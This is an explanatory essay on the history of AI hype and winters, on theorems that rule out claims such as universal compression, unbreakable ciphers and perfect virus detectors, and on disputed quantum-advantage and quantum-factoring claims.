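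They had no such theorem about networks that learn in several layers, only an intuition that extending perceptrons in this way would be "sterile". Rosenblatt's 1961 book already had chapters on perceptrons with more layers, and even a section on "back-propagating error correction". But these networks were hard to train. When a single-layer perceptron gives a wrong answer, its trainer can adjust the weights that led directly to it. With more layers, the trainer also has to work out which of the intermediate units was at fault. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference to the output and didn't help locate the fault. With units that respond gradually, one can calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method of this kind in 1986, and descendants of it train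 today's AI systems.

Most researchers dropped neural networks for a long time, but the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that the theorems alone did not force them to. In his view, the story that Minsky and Papert had shown the approach to be hopeless became official history because a rival school, symbolic AI, was taking over the field. Its researchers programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and Minsky was one of its leaders. Textbooks of the period fit Olazaran's argument. For example, Elaine Rich's widely used *Artificial Intelligence* (1983) dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, on the grounds that nobody had made it work.

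### Simon and Newell's forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who helped found symbolic AI, made the most famous predictions of the first boom. Simon announced the four predictions in a speech in November 1957, and the two men published them early in 1958. They predicted that all four would come true within ten years.

| Prediction | Position by 1968 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | The best programs played like ordinary amateurs | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
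| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, and later systems went much further |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | Computer music was a curiosity | By the 1990s David Cope's program was writing pieces that some listeners took for Bach |
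| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | A minority were | Computer models became common, but most theories never took this form |

Simon and Newell had some evidence. With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. But the theorems had short proofs, and people had already proved them.

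A program like this searches through sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If there are ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and a hundred billion billion twenty-step ones. A computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years to try all the twenty-step sequences. Better rules of thumb can shorten the search, but a program's success on five-step proofs is little evidence that it can find twenty-step ones.

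Simon didn't become more cautious. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to replace people in every organisational job in "much less than 25 years". That hadn't happened by 1985. Haigh points out that forecasts in other parts of computing, such as graphics and databases, were also wildly optimistic in these years, but that engineers eventually met or beat them. Optimism alone was therefore a poor guide to which forecasts would fail.

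Some researchers dealt with the explosion of possibilities by limiting their programs to small, artificial worlds. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT finished SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in English. It could answer complicated questions, such as whether any object was larger than all the pyramids but narrower than whatever it was resting on. Many people hoped the same techniques would work for English in general, but attempts to extend them failed. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the published conversation and that the program was unreliable even when the subject was blocks.

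### The Lighthill report and the missing winter

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but not of the work meant to join them into a general science of intelligent machines, which included most research on robots. He argued that researchers had underestimated how quickly the number of possibilities grows as problems get larger, and that programs succeeded mainly where programmers had supplied a lot of knowledge about a narrow problem.

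The council printed replies along with the survey. Donald Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory, at Edinburgh, rejected Lighthill's three-way division. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the part Lighthill disliked was worth studying for its own sake. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought AI's main value was to theories of the mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science". In a review the next year, the American John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said Lighthill had overlooked that one could study problem-solving in general, whether or not it resembled what brains do. He conceded that much AI work had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what anyone has learned from it.

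The replies showed that Lighthill's categories fit the subject poorly, but they didn't answer his point about how search scales. According to Haigh, the council had commissioned him specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. That is a reason to doubt his funding recommendations, but not his point about search.

Interest in AI grew during the 1970s, although Lighthill's report is popularly believed to have set off a worldwide AI winter from 1974 to 1980. Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the decade. These figures don't measure funding, which a few famous laboratories did lose. Haigh suggests that the legend grew because their staff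 and graduates wrote most of the memoirs. Lighthill's report may not have caused even those losses. In 1973 the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, from paying for work without a direct military purpose.

### Expert systems

The second boom started from a conclusion close to Lighthill's, that programs need knowledge about a particular subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford promoted expert systems, which applied hundreds of if-then rules to a narrow task. "Knowledge engineers" got the rules by interviewing specialists, tried them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, and asked the specialists for corrections.

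The early evidence for expert systems was stronger than Dostert's. In a 1979 trial, outside specialists rated treatment recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had made them. They rated recommendations from Mycin, a Stanford program, at least as highly as those from the university's own infectious disease experts. But the trial covered only ten cases of one disease and did not test how the program would fit into a hospital's daily work. Doctors never used it routinely.

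The commercial showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON, which began with 480 rules, worked out how to fit the parts together. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

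The savings appear to have been real, but upkeep was expensive. Each new product could require new rules and break old ones. For example, a rule that puts a disk controller in the first free slot works until an engineer designs a part that fits only that slot. Even the original 480 rules formed about 115,000 pairs that might conflict. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

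DEC could afford this. If each of those people cost $100,000 a year, the bill was about $6 million, far less than the reported savings. A company with a tenth of DEC's sales but just as many products would have saved perhaps $4 million and needed nearly as many staff, because the number of rules depends on the range of products, not on sales. Buyers who expected XCON's results were extrapolating from an unusually favourable case. DEC had a huge volume of orders, a complete catalogue of parts and a clear way to tell whether a configuration was right. Many companies that bought expert-system software, which was meant to replace scarce experts, found that they had to hire a new kind of expert, and few could keep doing so.

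Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, amid doubts about whether they were practical. But companies found they could run relational databases themselves, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

### The Fifth Generation and the crash

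Governments made the boom bigger. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would run many steps of logical reasoning at once and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national effort like the space shuttle programme. The United States and Britain both launched large programmes in response to Japan's plan, which had not yet produced any results.

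The Japanese researchers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but none that could converse freely. The project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent more than $400 million on it. By then, ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that industry had little use for the specialised ones. American companies that made computers for AI programs, including two that had grown out of MIT, lost their market to ordinary machines in the same way.

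A few insiders had warned of trouble. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott, who had criticised "wishful mnemonics", described a worst case in which military self-driving vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation made no progress, start-ups closed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He called this unlikely, but most of it happened. DARPA gave up its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards.

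This winter was real, and Haigh estimates that it lasted about two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Research probably fell less, because many people working on neural networks called their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". In South Korea, AI funding and publications even rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

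### What the cuts cost

The critics were mostly right about the systems of their time. Machine translation in 1966 was slow, expensive and hard to read, and few companies in 1989 could make an expert system worth its cost. But funders and other researchers often treated a failed product as proof that the whole approach was wrong. American work on translation fell behind that of Europe and Japan, and neural networks had little support during years when researchers might have found better ways to train them. DARPA abandoned its vehicle project, but later researchers on self-driving cars built on work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon.

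Nobody can say how many years these cuts delayed progress. The translation methods that eventually succeeded needed large collections of digital text and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. Continued funding might not have produced them much sooner, but it would have kept more people working on the problem. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, had proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on basic research into language and computers at four or five centres. Each would be large enough to work with full-sized dictionaries and grammars, since miniature models of language had, he warned, "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

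## Which claims can be rejected because they contradict a theorem?

A reader can reject a claim without testing the product if the claim contradicts a theorem and meets all of that theorem's assumptions. Examples include a program that shrinks every file and restores it exactly, a cipher that gives perfect secrecy with a key shorter than the message, and a virus detector that is never wrong. Checking the assumptions is harder, because people often cite theorems against things they don't cover.

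### Why no program can shrink every file

Lossless compression rewrites a file in fewer bits, the 0s and 1s that computers store, so that a second program can restore it exactly. Zip programs do this by exploiting repetition, and they work well on most documents, but no program can losslessly shrink every file.

There are eight three-bit files, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter files: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty file. If a program shrank all eight, at least two would turn into the same shorter file, and the decompression program could not restore both.

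The same argument works at any length. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, which is always one too few. The argument depends only on the number of files, so it applies however the program works.

At least one file must fail to shrink, and nearly all can't shrink by much. To shrink an *n*-bit file by 10 bits or more, a program has to turn it into a file of at most *n* − 10 bits. There are only 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 such files, so fewer than 1 file in 512 can shrink that far. Fewer than one in 600 billion billion billion can shrink by 100 bits, which is about 12 letters of ordinary text.

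Zip programs are still useful because the files people keep are a tiny, highly patterned minority of all possible files. A program can give those files short codes and store the rest unchanged, with one extra bit at the front to show which it did.

### Compressors that ran on their own output

In 1992 WEB Technologies, a company in Smyrna, Georgia, announced a program called DataFiles/16. The company said the program would shrink any file larger than 64 kilobytes to about a sixteenth of its size, and could be run again on its own output until almost any amount of data fitted into 1,024 bytes. The CS Field Guide, an online textbook, points out that such a compressor would let anyone download any file in a fraction of a second.

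Gailly (1999) recorded what happened next in *comp.compression Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for an internet discussion group. The company's head of sales told *Byte* magazine that the method was not subject to the laws of information theory. This didn't answer the counting argument, which doesn't use information theory. A *Byte* reporter tried a test version, which made files smaller, but the restored files looked nothing like the originals. The company postponed the software in favour of a chip, then blamed a rare case in which four numbers in a matrix were equal. In August it said its programmers could not solve the problem and there would be no product. When *Byte* tried to follow up its story, it found the company's telephone disconnected.

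The people at WEB may have believed their program worked. Two files that compressed to the same output would have looked like an ordinary bug to its programmers. But they could never have fully fixed it, because giving those two files different outputs would have made other files share an output.

Jules Gilbert, who advertised compressors on the same discussion group in 1996, made a claim that sounded more modest. He said his methods worked only on data that looked random, which they reduced to a third of its size or less, several times over. Compressing only such data is no easier, because nearly all possible files look random. Gilbert accepted that *N* bits can distinguish only 2ᴺ messages, but said this had nothing to do with what the bits "mean". The limit applies whatever anyone takes the bits to mean, because a decompression program that receives the same bits twice will produce the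 same file twice.

Matthew Burch gave up more readily. He applied for a patent on a method in December 1997 and admitted a few days later that it was flawed. He then announced a second method, based on prime numbers, and soon admitted the same about that one. A patent is poor evidence that an invention works, since the US patent office granted David James one in 1996 for compressing random data.

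Some methods seem to work because they store part of the data outside the file. Gailly's extreme example is to treat the whole file as one enormous number, use that number as a file name, and call the compressed file empty. Mike Goldman, a member of the group, offered $5,000 to anyone who could send him a decompressor and a compressed file that together were smaller than a file he supplied. In 2001 Patrick Craig asked whether he could send several compressed files, and Goldman agreed. Craig split the data into more than 200 pieces at occurrences of a particular character, which he left out. His decompressor joined the pieces and put the character back between them. The pieces were smaller in total, but the computer also had to record where each one ended, which took more room than Craig had saved by leaving out the character. Goldman refused to pay.

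### A film in eight kilobytes

Jan Sloot, a Dutch television repairman, claimed in the 1990s that he could store a complete film in about 8 kilobytes. He demonstrated a device that played films, and attracted investors, including Roel Pieper, a former senior executive at Philips. Sloot died of a heart attack in July 1999, shortly before he was due to complete a deal. Nobody has found a working version of his program.

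People often cite the counting argument against Sloot, but it needs care. Eight kilobytes is 65,536 bits, which allows 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible keys. That is far more than the number of films anyone will ever make, so each existing film could have its own key. Even a four-byte serial number would be enough if the player already contained the films. The claim is interesting only if the player can also show films made after it was built.

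Eight kilobytes is far too small for a new film. A lecture at Gresham College (2021) used the Bond film *No Time to Die* as an example. It lasts 163 minutes and in high resolution has 8,294,400 pixels in each frame. At three bytes per pixel and 24 frames a second, the film takes up nearly 6 terabytes. Streaming services send such a film in perhaps 20 gigabytes, about 300 times less, mostly by dropping detail that viewers won't miss. Sloot's figure would require a reduction of about 700 million times. It leaves fewer than seven bits for each second of picture and sound, enough to choose among roughly a hundred possibilities. Even the dialogue wouldn't fit, because a script with 10,000 words of it takes up about 20 kilobytes after ordinary zip compression.

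These figures are estimates of how much information a film contains, not a theorem, but the gap is far too large for better engineering to close. The simplest explanation of the demonstrations is that the films were stored in the machine, though nobody has proved this. An investor could have tested it by keeping the player, filming the street outside and asking Sloot for the key to that film.

### What Shannon proved about unbreakable ciphers

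Sellers of encryption software sometimes claim that nobody can break their product. This is true of one cipher, the one-time pad, provided the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never reused. In a 1949 paper, the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that someone who intercepts a message encrypted this way learns nothing about its contents except perhaps its length, however powerful their computer is.

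Suppose a broker wants to send the word SELL. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key, YVBQ, letter by letter, starting again from A when she passes Z. The result is QZMB. A spy who tries the key YVBQ will get SELL, but if he tries JLBY he will get HOLD. Every other four-letter word also has a key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the intercepted letters give him no reason to prefer one word to another.

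Shannon also proved, with another counting argument, that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there are fewer keys than messages, a spy with unlimited time can try every key on the intercepted text and rule out the messages that no key produces.

Many products therefore stretch a short key into a long one, which loses the guarantee. Citizendium's *Snake oil (cryptography)* points out that such a product is a stream cipher rather than a one-time pad. A good stream cipher is safe in practice, since nobody can try all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key, but Shannon's proof doesn't apply to it. Reusing a pad is worse, because if a spy subtracts one encrypted message from another that used the same key, the key cancels out and only the difference between the two original texts remains. American codebreakers read parts of thousands of Soviet messages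 from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued some pads twice.

Even a perfect pad guarantees only secrecy. If the spy correctly guesses that the broker wrote SELL, he can replace QZMB with FJMT without knowing the key, and the recipient will read HOLD.

### Snake oil

One-time pads are impractical for most customers, who would have to deliver as much secret key as they have data to send. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter, therefore put claims to sell one on his list of nine warning signs of "snake oil", or quack encryption. The others were:

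- meaningless mathematical language
- new mathematics
- secret algorithms
- obvious ignorance of the field
- absurdly long keys
- unsupported claims
- supposed proofs of security
- contests to crack the product

Schneier thought that most bad products came from well-meaning people, because anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. A company called Meganet offered a supposed proof that explained how a one-time pad works, asserted that its product behaved the same way, and added some statistical tests. The tests couldn't settle whether it did, because the digits of pi also pass the usual tests for randomness, and anybody can calculate them.

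Schneier said his warning signs were neither necessary nor sufficient, so a product could show none of them and still be insecure, and a good one might show some. For example, RSA, the widely used cipher that three MIT researchers invented in 1977, used new mathematics and came with a contest to crack it. But its inventors published the method, and others have been attacking it ever since.

### Crown Sterling

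Unlike the one-time pad, RSA has no proof of security. It relies on the difficulty of factoring, which in this case means finding the two large prime numbers multiplied together to make a key. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that there isn't one, so a claim to have broken RSA can't be rejected for contradicting a theorem.

In 2019 Crown Sterling, a California company, made that claim while promoting a replacement called TIME AI. Schneier's *The Doghouse* reports that the company described this as "quantum AI encryption" that used time and "music's infinite variability". SecurityWeek reported that the company paid $115,000 for a sponsorship that included a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and sued the organiser after audience members disrupted the talk.

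The company's founder and a colleague had described their mathematics in *Accurate and Infinite Prime Prediction from Novel Quasi-Prime Analytical Methodology* (Grant and Ghannam, 2019), which arranges the numbers that are not multiples of 2 or 3 in a multiplication table. Any such number above 1 that never appears as a product in the table is prime, and the row and column of a product give its factors. This is true, but factoring a typical RSA key of 617 digits this way would require a table with about 10³⁰⁸ rows, or a quick way to find the right row, which is the original problem. Grant and Ghannam calculated that their rules cut the search to about 27% of the numbers, which still leaves more than 10³⁰⁷.

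The paper reported "excellent" speed but gave no running times. It also said that if a number ends in 1, its two prime factors must end in 3 and 7 or both end in 1. But 551, which appears in the paper's table, is 19 × 29.

In September 2019 Crown Sterling announced that it had broken two 256-bit keys in about 50 seconds. Schneier pointed out in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago* (2019) that nobody had ever considered keys that short secure. The company also said it could break 512-bit keys in five hours, which would match a record from 1999. Neither result showed that it could break the keys in use, and each extra digit makes factoring harder. A company founded by RSA's inventors had published a list of large numbers as a factoring challenge. Schneier suggested that a better test would be for Crown Sterling to factor one that nobody had factored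 yet, which it could do without revealing its method.

An engineer named Eric Lu passed this kind of test in September 2026. He posted a 130-digit number online and said that it divided RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* noted that anyone could check this with one division, so the claim could be verified even though Lu hardly explained his method and joked that he had used pencil and paper. Later that month, an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number with help from the company's AI model, Claude.

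In late November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor numbers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented. Such a discovery would not contradict any known theorem, so the sensible response was to ask for the factors of a number nobody had factored before.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can change. On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company found the attack using unreleased Claude models. According to a group of cryptographers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs a large quantum computer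 and, at the sizes the standards use, far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. But it showed that making the keys longer would add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. No discovery of this kind could weaken a properly used one-time pad, because its security doesn't depend on a problem being hard.

### Perfect virus detectors

In the 1980s the American computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless software. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then does nothing if the detector reports a virus and spreads if it reports that the program is harmless. The detector would be wrong either way. In 1936 Alan Turing had used a similar argument to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which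 is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

An advertisement that claims a detector never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm is therefore false. Antivirus software can still be very good, and can even catch every virus if its makers accept false alarms. A company that reports catching all the viruses in last month's test doesn't contradict Cohen's theorem either.

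### Where the theorems stop

Other impossibility results have gaps like this, which engineers exploit. The counting argument applies only if the restored file must match the original exactly. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, often reduces a picture to a tenth of its size by discarding fine detail. Someone who had dismissed digital video in 1990 because "you can't compress everything" would have drawn a false conclusion from a true theorem. Researchers made a similar mistake when they assumed that theorems about simple perceptrons also applied to networks that learn in several layers.

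A program can also avoid the difficulty by giving approximate answers. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can always find the shortest route through a set of delivery stops, though nobody has proved it. But a fast method from 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, as long as no detour is shorter than going direct. Practical programs usually come within a few per cent, close enough that a haulage firm can save plenty of fuel.

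### "No free lunch"

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are especially easy to misuse. One of them shows that all methods of learning from examples do equally well on cases they haven't seen, if their results are averaged over every possible pattern in the data and each pattern counts equally. Some critics of AI take this to mean that a general-purpose learning system is impossible.

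For example, suppose it has rained three days running and two programs have to predict the fourth day's weather. One predicts more rain, and the other always predicts a change. Only two four-day patterns begin with three days of rain, one ending in rain and one ending dry. If both count equally, each program is right half the time. The same holds for any other history, so neither program is better on average.

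The weak point is the assumption that all patterns count equally. By the counting argument, fewer than 1 pattern in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the full list of its outcomes, so the average is almost entirely over random noise, which nobody can predict. In the real world, wet days tend to follow wet days, and neighbouring dots in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A program designed to use these regularities can do well on many real tasks and do worse only on patterns that don't occur in the real world. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks designed for images could also pick up patterns in data from unrelated fields.

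The no-free-lunch theorem refutes any claim that a program learns without making assumptions, or that it beats every rival on every conceivable problem. But the theorem applies to any method of learning from examples, including the ones people use, so if it ruled out general-purpose learning by machines, it would rule it out for people too.

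## Which quantum computing claims have held up?

The best-supported claim in quantum computing is that error correction works, meaning that engineers can store quantum information more reliably by spreading it over more hardware. Claims that a quantum computer has outperformed every classical (ordinary) computer have a mixed record, and several failed once somebody wrote a better classical program. Most published records for factoring numbers on quantum computers are stunts. Microsoft has not convinced many physicists that its "topological" hardware works.

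### What a quantum computer does

A quantum computer works with qubits. A group of qubits has a number called an amplitude for every string of 0s and 1s it could produce, so 3 qubits have 8 amplitudes and 50 have about a quadrillion. Each operation changes the amplitudes. Measuring the qubits produces a single string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel one another. A good quantum program makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up.

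A single qubit can show the cancelling. A standard operation turns a definite 0 into an even chance of 0 or 1, like a coin toss. Repeating the operation gives two routes to 1, with amplitudes of +½ and −½, which cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +½ each, which add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to give 0, whereas a second coin toss would still be random.

A quantum computer can do some searches with far fewer checks than an ordinary computer, but it doesn't "try all answers at once", as popular articles often say. It can have an amplitude for each of a million answers, but if the amplitudes are equal, measuring it gives one answer at random, which is no better than guessing. Suppose one of the million answers is right and the only way to find it is to check candidates. An ordinary computer needs about 500,000 checks on average, while a machine that really tried every answer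 at once would need one. The best quantum method, which Lov Grover published in 1996, needs about 785, and other researchers have proved that no quantum program can do much better.

Much larger savings require a pattern in the problem that the program can use to make wrong answers cancel. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof that quantum computers can get by with exponentially fewer reads of their input only when the problem has this kind of pattern. Factoring has one, but most business problems have no known pattern that would help.

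### D-Wave and the choice of opponent

Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a defined task faster or with fewer resources than the best available classical method. The Canadian company D-Wave spent years claiming a similar advantage over weaker classical methods.

D-Wave is best known for quantum annealers, which are not general-purpose computers. An annealer contains tiny superconducting loops that behave like magnets pointing up or down. The user specifies which pairs should match and which should differ, and the machine is designed to settle into the arrangement that breaks the fewest of these rules. Some rules have to be broken because, for example, three magnets can't all differ from one another when each can only point up or down. Physicists call a large system with many such conflicts a spin glass.

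In 2007 D-Wave demonstrated a 16-qubit machine on a Sudoku puzzle and a seating plan. Sixteen qubits can give only 65,536 different answers, so a laptop could have tried them all almost instantly. In 2013 newspapers reported that a newer model was 3,600 times faster than an ordinary computer. The figure came from a test by Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist and consultant to D-Wave, who had compared the machine with general-purpose commercial software. Alex Selby, a British mathematician, then wrote a program specially for the layout of D-Wave's chip. Running on an ordinary computer, it solved the same kind of problem at least as fast as D-Wave's machine.

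Rønnow and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, tried to settle what would count. They divided the classical running time by the quantum running time and asked whether the ratio grew as the problems got larger. A machine that is ten times faster at every size may just have quicker electronics. They also separated five kinds of speedup according to what the quantum computer has to beat:

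| Kind of speedup | What the quantum computer has to beat |
|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible classical method, with a mathematical proof |
| Strong | The best classical method that exists, whether or not anyone has found it |
| Ordinary | The best classical method anyone has found |
| Potential | One particular classical method, or a few of them |
| Limited | A classical method that works in a similar way to the quantum one |

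They then ran random spin glass problems on a 503-qubit D-Wave Two and found no evidence of a speedup across the problems as a whole. They also identified how a careless tester could see a quantum speedup by mistake. The machine's shortest run took 20 microseconds, which was longer than small problems needed, so its running time rose very little as the problems grew.

Random problems might have been too easy to reveal what the machine could do, so for *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015), Hen, Job and colleagues built problems whose difficulty they could adjust. They found no evidence of a speedup on the hardest ones but couldn't rule one out on some of the easier ones. Later that year, Google researchers reported that a newer D-Wave machine was up to 100 million times faster than simulated annealing, a classical method, running on one processor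 core. This was a limited speedup, and they acknowledged that other classical programs were faster.

### Google's 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google announced that Sycamore, a 53-qubit chip, had completed a task in 200 seconds that would take Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, 10,000 years. The task was to apply a random sequence of operations to the qubits, measure them to get a string of 53 bits, and repeat this a million times. The operations make some strings more likely than others, and the aim is to produce strings in the right proportions. The strings have no practical use, but Google chose the task because it seemed very hard for a classical computer.

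IBM, which had built Summit, replied within days that the machine would need only two and a half days. Google had assumed that Summit couldn't store all the amplitudes, and had based its estimate on a slower method that avoids storing them. The 2⁵³ amplitudes take up about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. That was far more than Summit's working memory could hold, but its disks could hold 250 petabytes. IBM's figure was also a calculation, and nobody ran the program. Every extra qubit doubles the storage, so for 60 qubits IBM's method would have needed more than 9,000 petabytes.

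Other researchers found methods that needed less computation, and ran them. In 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced a million samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs). They took advantage of the fact that only about one in 500 of Sycamore's runs was free of errors, so a classical program could match it while also being mostly wrong. In 2024 another Chinese group used 1,432 GPUs to produce three million samples in 86 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore.

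Google's experiment was sound, and for a time its chip probably was the fastest machine for this task. But 10,000 years was an estimate for the classical methods Google had considered, and reports often treated it as a fact about classical computers in general. The later simulations don't automatically show that classical computers can match Google's larger experiments, such as the one on its 105-qubit Willow chip in December 2024. Google said a supercomputer would need 10 septillion years (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to match that one. This estimate is no firmer than the first, because it also depends on nobody finding a better classical method.

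Such large experiments are also hard to check, because checking the results can itself be too much work for a classical machine, as Starr (2026) explains in *Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't*. Google usually checks smaller or simpler versions and extrapolates. In October 2025 it tried a different task, Quantum Echoes, which produces a single measurable quantity instead of random strings, so a second quantum computer could repeat the calculation to check the answer. Google estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer, would need 3.2 years for a calculation that took Willow about two hours.

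### D-Wave's second attempt

D-Wave made a stronger claim in *Science* in March 2025. Its researchers used an annealer to simulate how spin glasses change when the forces on them change quickly, and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match their hardest results. This time the task was a recognised physics problem, and they compared their machine with several leading classical methods.

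Two groups challenged the claim the same month. Joseph Tindall and colleagues, mostly at the Flatiron Institute in New York, used tensor networks, which save memory by storing only the strongest links between qubits. The group reported matching or beating the annealer's accuracy on several of the two- and three-dimensional arrangements. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo in Lausanne simulated up to 128 qubits in three days on four GPUs. D-Wave answered that neither group had covered its largest problems or the arrangements with the most distant connections.

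That answer was reasonable because it named cases the critics could try next. But it also meant that any advantage D-Wave had covered fewer problems than the announcement had suggested. In August 2026, Hernández reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that classical computation was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some spin glasses, though this doesn't settle the remaining cases.

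### How to factor a number when you know the answer

Factoring looks like a better test, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large, reliable quantum computer could factor numbers far faster than any known classical method. His method relies on finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. For the numbers used in encryption, the pattern is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to find, so Shor's method uses a quantum computer to find it.

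An experimenter who already knows the factors can choose a starting number with a much shorter pattern. When divided by 15, the powers of 4 leave remainders of 4, 1, 4, 1, a pattern of length 2, and the numbers on either side of 4 are the factors, 3 and 5. Every product of two different odd primes has a starting number like this, but finding it is as hard as factoring. John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo of IBM made fun of the practice in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (2013). They "factored" a 20,000-bit number with a procedure that needs only two qubits, and pointed out that tossing a coin would work as well.

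Other records used a classical computer to do nearly all the work. *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits* (2014) explains how an experiment in 2012 factored 143. The experimenters assumed that both factors had four binary digits. The first and last digits had to be 1, which left two unknown digits in each factor, *p*₁ and *p*₂ in one and *q*₁ and *q*₂ in the other. Writing out the multiplication and simplifying it by hand left three equations:

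- *p*₁ + *q*₁ = 1
- *p*₂ + *q*₂ = 1
- *p*₂*q*₁ + *p*₁*q*₂ = 1

There are only 16 combinations to try. One that works is *p*₁ = 1, *p*₂ = 0, *q*₁ = 0 and *q*₂ = 1, which gives 1011 and 1101, or 11 and 13. The larger number, 56,153, reduces to equally simple equations because its factors, 233 and 241, are almost the same in binary. A pocket calculator is enough to factor it. The square root of 56,153 is just under 237, and 237² is 56,169, which is 16 more than 56,153. Since 16 is 4², the factors are 237 − 4 and 237 + 4.

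The same weakness explains a more alarming headline, that Chinese researchers had used a D-Wave machine to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number, the size in common use. *First Successful Factorization of RSA-2048 by Quantum Computer?* points out that the two primes differed in only two specific bits, so one was, for example, the other plus 6. The calculator method finds such primes at the first attempt, if the calculator can handle 617 digits. Real keys use randomly chosen primes, which are almost never so close together.

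Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus reviewed these records in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025). They reproduced the 2,048-bit result on a home computer from 1981. They also got a dog to bark three times, which gave a factor of both 15 and 21. The paper is a joke, but Gutmann and Neuhaus seriously propose that experimenters factor numbers made from random primes they don't know, without first simplifying the problem on a classical computer.

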